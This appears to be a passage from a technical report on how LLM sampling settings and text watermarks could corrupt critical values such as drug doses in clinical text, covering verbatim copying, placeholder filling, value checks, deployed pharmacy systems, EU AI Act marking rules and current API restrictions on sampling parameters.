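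The result makes sense because a model that reasons without a watermark can reach a diagnosis or dose without interference, and then has a clear statement to copy into its answer. Watermarking the hidden reasoning also doesn't help a reader who sees only the answer.

But in clinical use, the final answer contains the dose. If "mg" has a probability of 99% in the answer, a green list with a δ of 3 still raises the average chance of "mcg" from 1% to 4.7%. The test used multiple-choice exam questions, where the answer mainly has to name and justify an option. A discharge letter has to reproduce many exact values, and the watermark would cover all of them. Rieff and colleagues note that their tests don't cover report writing or communication with patients.

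Answer-only marking therefore protects the model's thinking more than it protects the words a patient reads. A hospital could combine it with an exemption for doses, units and drug names in the answer, but the experiment didn't include this.

### Copying text from the source

A system that copies a passage from a document doesn't sample the passage's words, so temperature and watermarks can't change them. *SafeLLM* (2026) applies this approach to questions about clinical documents. The model selects relevant passages instead of rewriting them, and the system has to balance the risk of adding information against the risk of omitting something clinically important.

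Choosing what to copy remains difficult. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions about research papers on language processing, for which human experts had chosen the relevant passages. They measured how closely each system's selection matched the experts' using an F1 score, which penalises both extra and missing words. The best system, a small model trained for the task, scored 53.6 out of 100, and the best large language model scored 48.7.

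Some of the disagreement may be harmless, such as when one system includes an extra clause. But a system can also copy the wrong passage accurately. The methotrexate label gives different starting doses for rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis, so a system that copied the psoriasis line exactly for a patient with arthritis would still give the wrong dose. Copying "7.5 mg" without "once weekly" could be even more dangerous.

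*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) combines generated answers with exact quotations from clinical guidelines. Its tests check whether every factual claim has a citation, whether the quotation appears word for word in the source, and whether the quotation fully supports the claim. Ordinary software can perform the second check with certainty, and it would catch a quotation that changed "7.5" to "75". Only the third check can catch a missing "not" in the sentence beside a correct quotation. This check needs a language model to judge meaning, and the researchers validated the model's judgements against human ones.

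### Filling placeholders and checking values

Software can also insert exact values into the model's text. The model writes a sentence with placeholders for the drug, dose, unit and frequency, and the software fills them from the prescription. Sampling cannot turn 7.5 mg into 75 mg, because the model never generates the number. The model can still choose the wrong placeholder or write "Do not take" before a correct dose. If it has a 0.1% chance of choosing wrongly at each of 20 placeholders in a letter, and the errors are independent, about 2% of letters will contain at least one wrong placeholder. None of the studies discussed here measured how often these errors occur in medical text.

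Values can be checked after generation without restricting how the model writes the sentence. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes a protocol for verifying the numbers in an answer, because models can misstate figures even when they have the correct data. In one example, an answer gives Philippine economic growth in 2024 as 6% when the official figure is 5.7%. That answer would pass with a tolerance of half a percentage point, but a similar tolerance could be unsafe for a drug dose.

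A check that compares only numerical values would accept "1.0 mg" in place of "1 mg", although readers can mistake "1.0 mg" for 10 mg. It would also miss a change from "weekly" to "daily". A check for dosing instructions would need to cover the drug, number, unit, frequency and any negation together, and enforce safe notation.

Copying, filling and checking all depend on a correct source. *Proof-Carrying Numbers* cites an experiment in which researchers altered a drug dosage in the text they gave a model, and the model sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. This behaviour is dangerous when the source is right, and a value check would catch it. But if someone has entered 75 mg instead of 7.5 mg in the patient's record, the same check would reject the model's correct answer and accept a dose ten times too high.

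## Evidence from deployed systems

Amazon Pharmacy has tested a system on real prescriptions in which rules, rather than a language model, write the final dosing instruction. With this system, staff had to correct about a third fewer wrong directions. Google has tested its text watermark on about 20 million Gemini replies and found no drop in user ratings. Neither test measured whether watermarks or sampling settings cause errors in critical words. Outside researchers would now struggle to measure this on the strongest commercial models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withdrawn temperature and truncation settings from many of them.

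### Pharmacy directions written by rules

A prescription may read "1 tab po qwk", which the pharmacy has to turn into "Take 1 tablet by mouth once weekly" for the label. When researchers from Amazon and Stanford first gave this task to standard language models, the models made more errors on Amazon Pharmacy's data than the rule-based software that pharmacies already used (Stanford, 2025). Mohsen Bayati, one of the researchers, blames training that barely penalises a model for small errors such as "changing a dosage schedule from weekly to daily".

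Like ROUGE, the usual training formula does not account for what a patient would do with the wrong word. The penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If that probability is 0.4, the penalty is 0.92, whether the correct token is "weekly" or "Take".

The researchers' own system, MEDIC (medication direction copilot), appeared in 2024 and uses a language model further trained on about 1,000 directions annotated by experts. The model only extracts the core parts of a prescription, such as the dose, route and frequency. Rules taken from pharmacy practice then assemble these parts into a sentence. If a safety check fails, MEDIC stops instead of producing a direction.

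Sampling therefore can't turn "weekly" into "daily" while MEDIC writes the sentence. The model can still extract the wrong part, and if the doctor wrote "daily" by mistake, MEDIC will copy the mistake unless a check catches it.

The researchers counted near misses, which are wrong directions that someone corrects before they reach the patient. On 1,200 prescriptions, a model trained on 1.5 million past directions produced about 1.5 times as many near misses as MEDIC, and the leading general-purpose models of the time produced about 4.4 times as many. When Amazon Pharmacy used MEDIC in its live system, near misses fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, a summary on the US government patient safety site PSNet, gives the reduction as 3%, which looks like a misprint.

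A fall in near misses doesn't guarantee that patients receive fewer wrong directions, because the count also depends on how carefully staff check. Suppose a pharmacy produces 100 wrong directions a month and staff catch 90 of them. The table shows two ways near misses could then fall by a third.

| | Wrong directions | Near misses | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 90 | 10 |
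| Software makes fewer errors, staff check as before | 67 | 60 | 7 |
| Software makes as many errors, staff trust it and check less | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The first explanation is more likely for MEDIC, since it also made fewer errors than the other models on the 1,200 prescriptions. But the trial changed several things at once, including extraction, rules and safety checks, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also can't show that sampling caused the general-purpose models' errors. Those models date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

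Clear directions also prevent only some medication errors. Some of the methotrexate patients in EMA's review, for example, had confused their tablets with folic acid. In the comment *Using AI to improve medication safety*, Westbrook, Wabe and Raban (2024) accept that language models can put prescriptions into plain English but argue that reducing errors for patients will take more than that.

Other systems use a language model to look for errors people have made. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, pharmacists working with a model were significantly more accurate at identifying prescribing errors that could cause serious harm. The study used written cases from 16 specialties, so it doesn't show what happens on a busy ward.

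OpenAI released healthcare versions of its models on November 24, 2026. They include software designed for clinical questions and search the web using a dedicated index of medical sources. This could help a model find the right dose, but OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) mentions no rule for checking the dose in the finished answer against the source.

### Google's live test of SynthID-Text

The largest live test of a text watermark appeared in *Nature* in 2024. Dathathri and colleagues sent some users' requests to a watermarked version of Gemini and others to an ordinary version, then compared how often users gave the replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The two versions' ratings differed by hundredths of a percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to Nature Asia, the publisher's regional site, the test covered about 20 million replies, and the result applies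 to the watermark setting that preserves the model's distribution.

The theory predicts this result for that setting. The live test adds evidence that repeated contexts and other possible complications caused no noticeable problems in practice.

Ratings are a poor way to find rare dose errors, though. Suppose 10 million of the replies had a watermark, one in 100 of them stated a dose, and the watermark raised the share of wrong doses from 1 to 2 per 1,000. That would add 100 wrong doses. Even if every affected user noticed the error and clicked thumbs-down, the thumbs-down rate would rise by only 0.001 percentage points, less than the differences that the researchers attributed to chance. If only one user in 100 rates a reply, the watermark would add about one thumbs-down, or fewer because many users wouldn't notice the error.

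To detect such a rise reliably, someone would have to check the doses themselves. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of critical spans needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, n is about 23,500 spans per group, or 47,000 in total. The researchers would expect to find about 24 errors in the first group and 47 in the second.

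The formula assumes that errors are independent, but one confusing prompt may cause several errors in the same discharge letter. If each letter has 20 critical spans and the correlation between errors in the same letter is 0.05, the required number of spans rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. Each group would then need about 46,000 spans, or 2,300 letters.

Google had enough text for such a study. If one reply in 100 stated a dose, 20 million replies would contain 200,000 doses. Deciding which doses are wrong is difficult because each one has to be checked against a reliable source, and users often leave out the disease or the patient's weight.

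Google has since put the watermark, SynthID, into regular use, and Google DeepMind lists the Gemini app and website as places where it marks text. The list doesn't show whether hospital software that connects directly to Gemini also receives marked text. Anthropic's plan to watermark all Claude models would extend the practice to a second large provider.

### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. Organisations that use the AI must visibly label deepfakes and text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026), the labelling duty covers content that had no human review or editorial control.

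A discharge letter goes to one patient and isn't published, so the labelling duty would not normally apply to it. The marking duty falls on the company that provides the AI, and it has no general exception for text that a doctor has checked. But it exempts tools that assist with standard editing and tools that don't substantially change the user's input or its meaning. A program that corrects the grammar of a doctor's letter could therefore be exempt, while one that writes the letter from the patient's record is less likely to be.

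According to the European Commission's press release of June 10, 2026, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, the EU AI Act's transparency duties start on August 2, 2026. The EU amended the Act in July. The Commission originally proposed that the amendment give generative systems already on the market until February 2027 to start marking their output, so the deadline for those systems may be later.

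The code of practice is voluntary for companies, but the Act's duties are binding. *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, predicts that the code will become an important reference for showing compliance. The main concern it describes is that AI-generated content could deceive people or weaken trust in public information. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) quotes a broader objective that includes a high level of protection for health and safety. A watermark that changed doses in a model's output would work against that objective.

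The Act doesn't require companies to alter a model's choice of words. Its introductory text also mentions metadata, cryptographic proof of origin, logs and fingerprints as possible techniques. A company could store a fingerprint of every reply and let people check a text against them. This wouldn't change "mg" or "weekly", but an edited copy might no longer match, and patients might object to a company keeping even a fingerprint of their letters. Metadata doesn't change the words either, but it usually disappears when someone copies the text into another program.

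The marking duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, given the limits of each type of content. This qualification matters for short factual texts such as the methotrexate instruction, which has too few places where the wording could vary for an ordinary green-list watermark to be detected. To detect such a text from its words alone, a company would need a much stronger bias toward green-list words, which would risk more factual errors.

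### Sampling settings in current commercial models

Developers who use the leading models through an API can no longer use most of the settings examined in this report. The table summarises the companies' documentation for models released between July and November 2026.

| Model | Custom temperature and top-p |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only when reasoning is switched off |
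| Claude Fable 5.2 | Developers should omit them; some values cause an error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove these settings unless the reasoning effort is "none". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, and the changelog does not mention the settings being restored.

Support for logit bias is less clear. The GPT-6 guide doesn't list it among the settings to remove, but third-party notes by mixaill76 list it among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 reject. If the GPT-6 models inherited that restriction, there would be no need to repeat it in a guide for developers moving from GPT-5 models. Neither Anthropic's guide nor Google's notices mention logit bias.

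Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also rules out prefilling, in which the developer writes the start of the model's reply. A pharmacy could have used prefilling to supply "Take methotrexate 7.5 mg once weekly" and let the model write only the advice that follows. The pharmacy can still use its own software to insert that sentence after the model has finished.

Google announced on July 21, 2026 that it was phasing out temperature, top-p and top-k (Google, 2026). According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model ignores custom values for these settings and returns an error for frequency and presence penalties. Rejecting these penalties removes the risk that a frequency penalty will displace "mg" late in a long medication list.

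An API that ignores a setting without returning an error can mislead developers. A program that sets the temperature to zero when it writes dosing instructions will keep receiving normal replies, although the setting no longer has any effect. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach warns in a blog post that a successful request doesn't show that the model behaves as intended. He also reports that Google plans to make later model generations reject these settings with an error. If Google has kept to that plan, Gemini 4 Argon, released on October 13, rejects them.

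The effect on critical words depends on the settings the companies use internally. Users can no longer raise the temperature, which would make unlikely wrong words more common, or lower it, which would suppress them. According to mixaill76, OpenAI fixed the temperature of its earlier reasoning models at 1. At that setting, a wrong word with a 1% probability would keep that probability unless some hidden truncation removed it.

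Forced formats are the main remaining control over tokens. OpenAI still supports them for GPT-6, and Anthropic supports them for Claude Fable 5.2, except for organisations that manage their own encryption keys. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* recommends that developers who want more predictable output use a format schema and choose a reasoning level. A schema can ensure that a dose field contains a number, but not that the number is right.

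GPT-6 Astra doesn't return token probabilities either, so a hospital can't calculate the entropy of a dose and send uncertain ones to a pharmacist. It can instead ask the same question several times and compare the answers, but this costs more and misses errors that the model makes almost every time. For the same reason, researchers can't repeat most of the temperature and entropy experiments on this model, though they can run them on open models, where they control every setting.

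### Tracing a wrong dose to its cause

Suppose a patient's letter gives a dose in "mcg" instead of "mg", and the model's provider uses a green-list watermark with δ = 2. If the right unit would have a probability of 99% without the watermark, the watermark raises the average chance of this error from 1% to 2.3%. Across many such letters, it would cause about 57% of the errors, but no one can tell from the text of one letter whether the watermark caused its error.

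The company could learn more by using its secret key to reconstruct the green list. If "mcg" was green and "mg" was red, the watermark raised the chance of the error from 1% to 6.9%, so it would be responsible for about 86% of errors in that situation. If both units had the same colour, the bias had no direct effect on the choice, though earlier changes to the text could still have made the wrong unit more likely.

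A more direct test would be to generate the continuation after "7.5" many times with the watermark on and many times with it off. In the unfavourable case, about 170 continuations in each condition would usually be enough to tell the two error rates apart. Only the company can switch the watermark off, and it would need the original prompt, the exact version of the model and all the sampling settings. Medication error reports usually record only the drug and the type of error, which isn't enough information to run the test.
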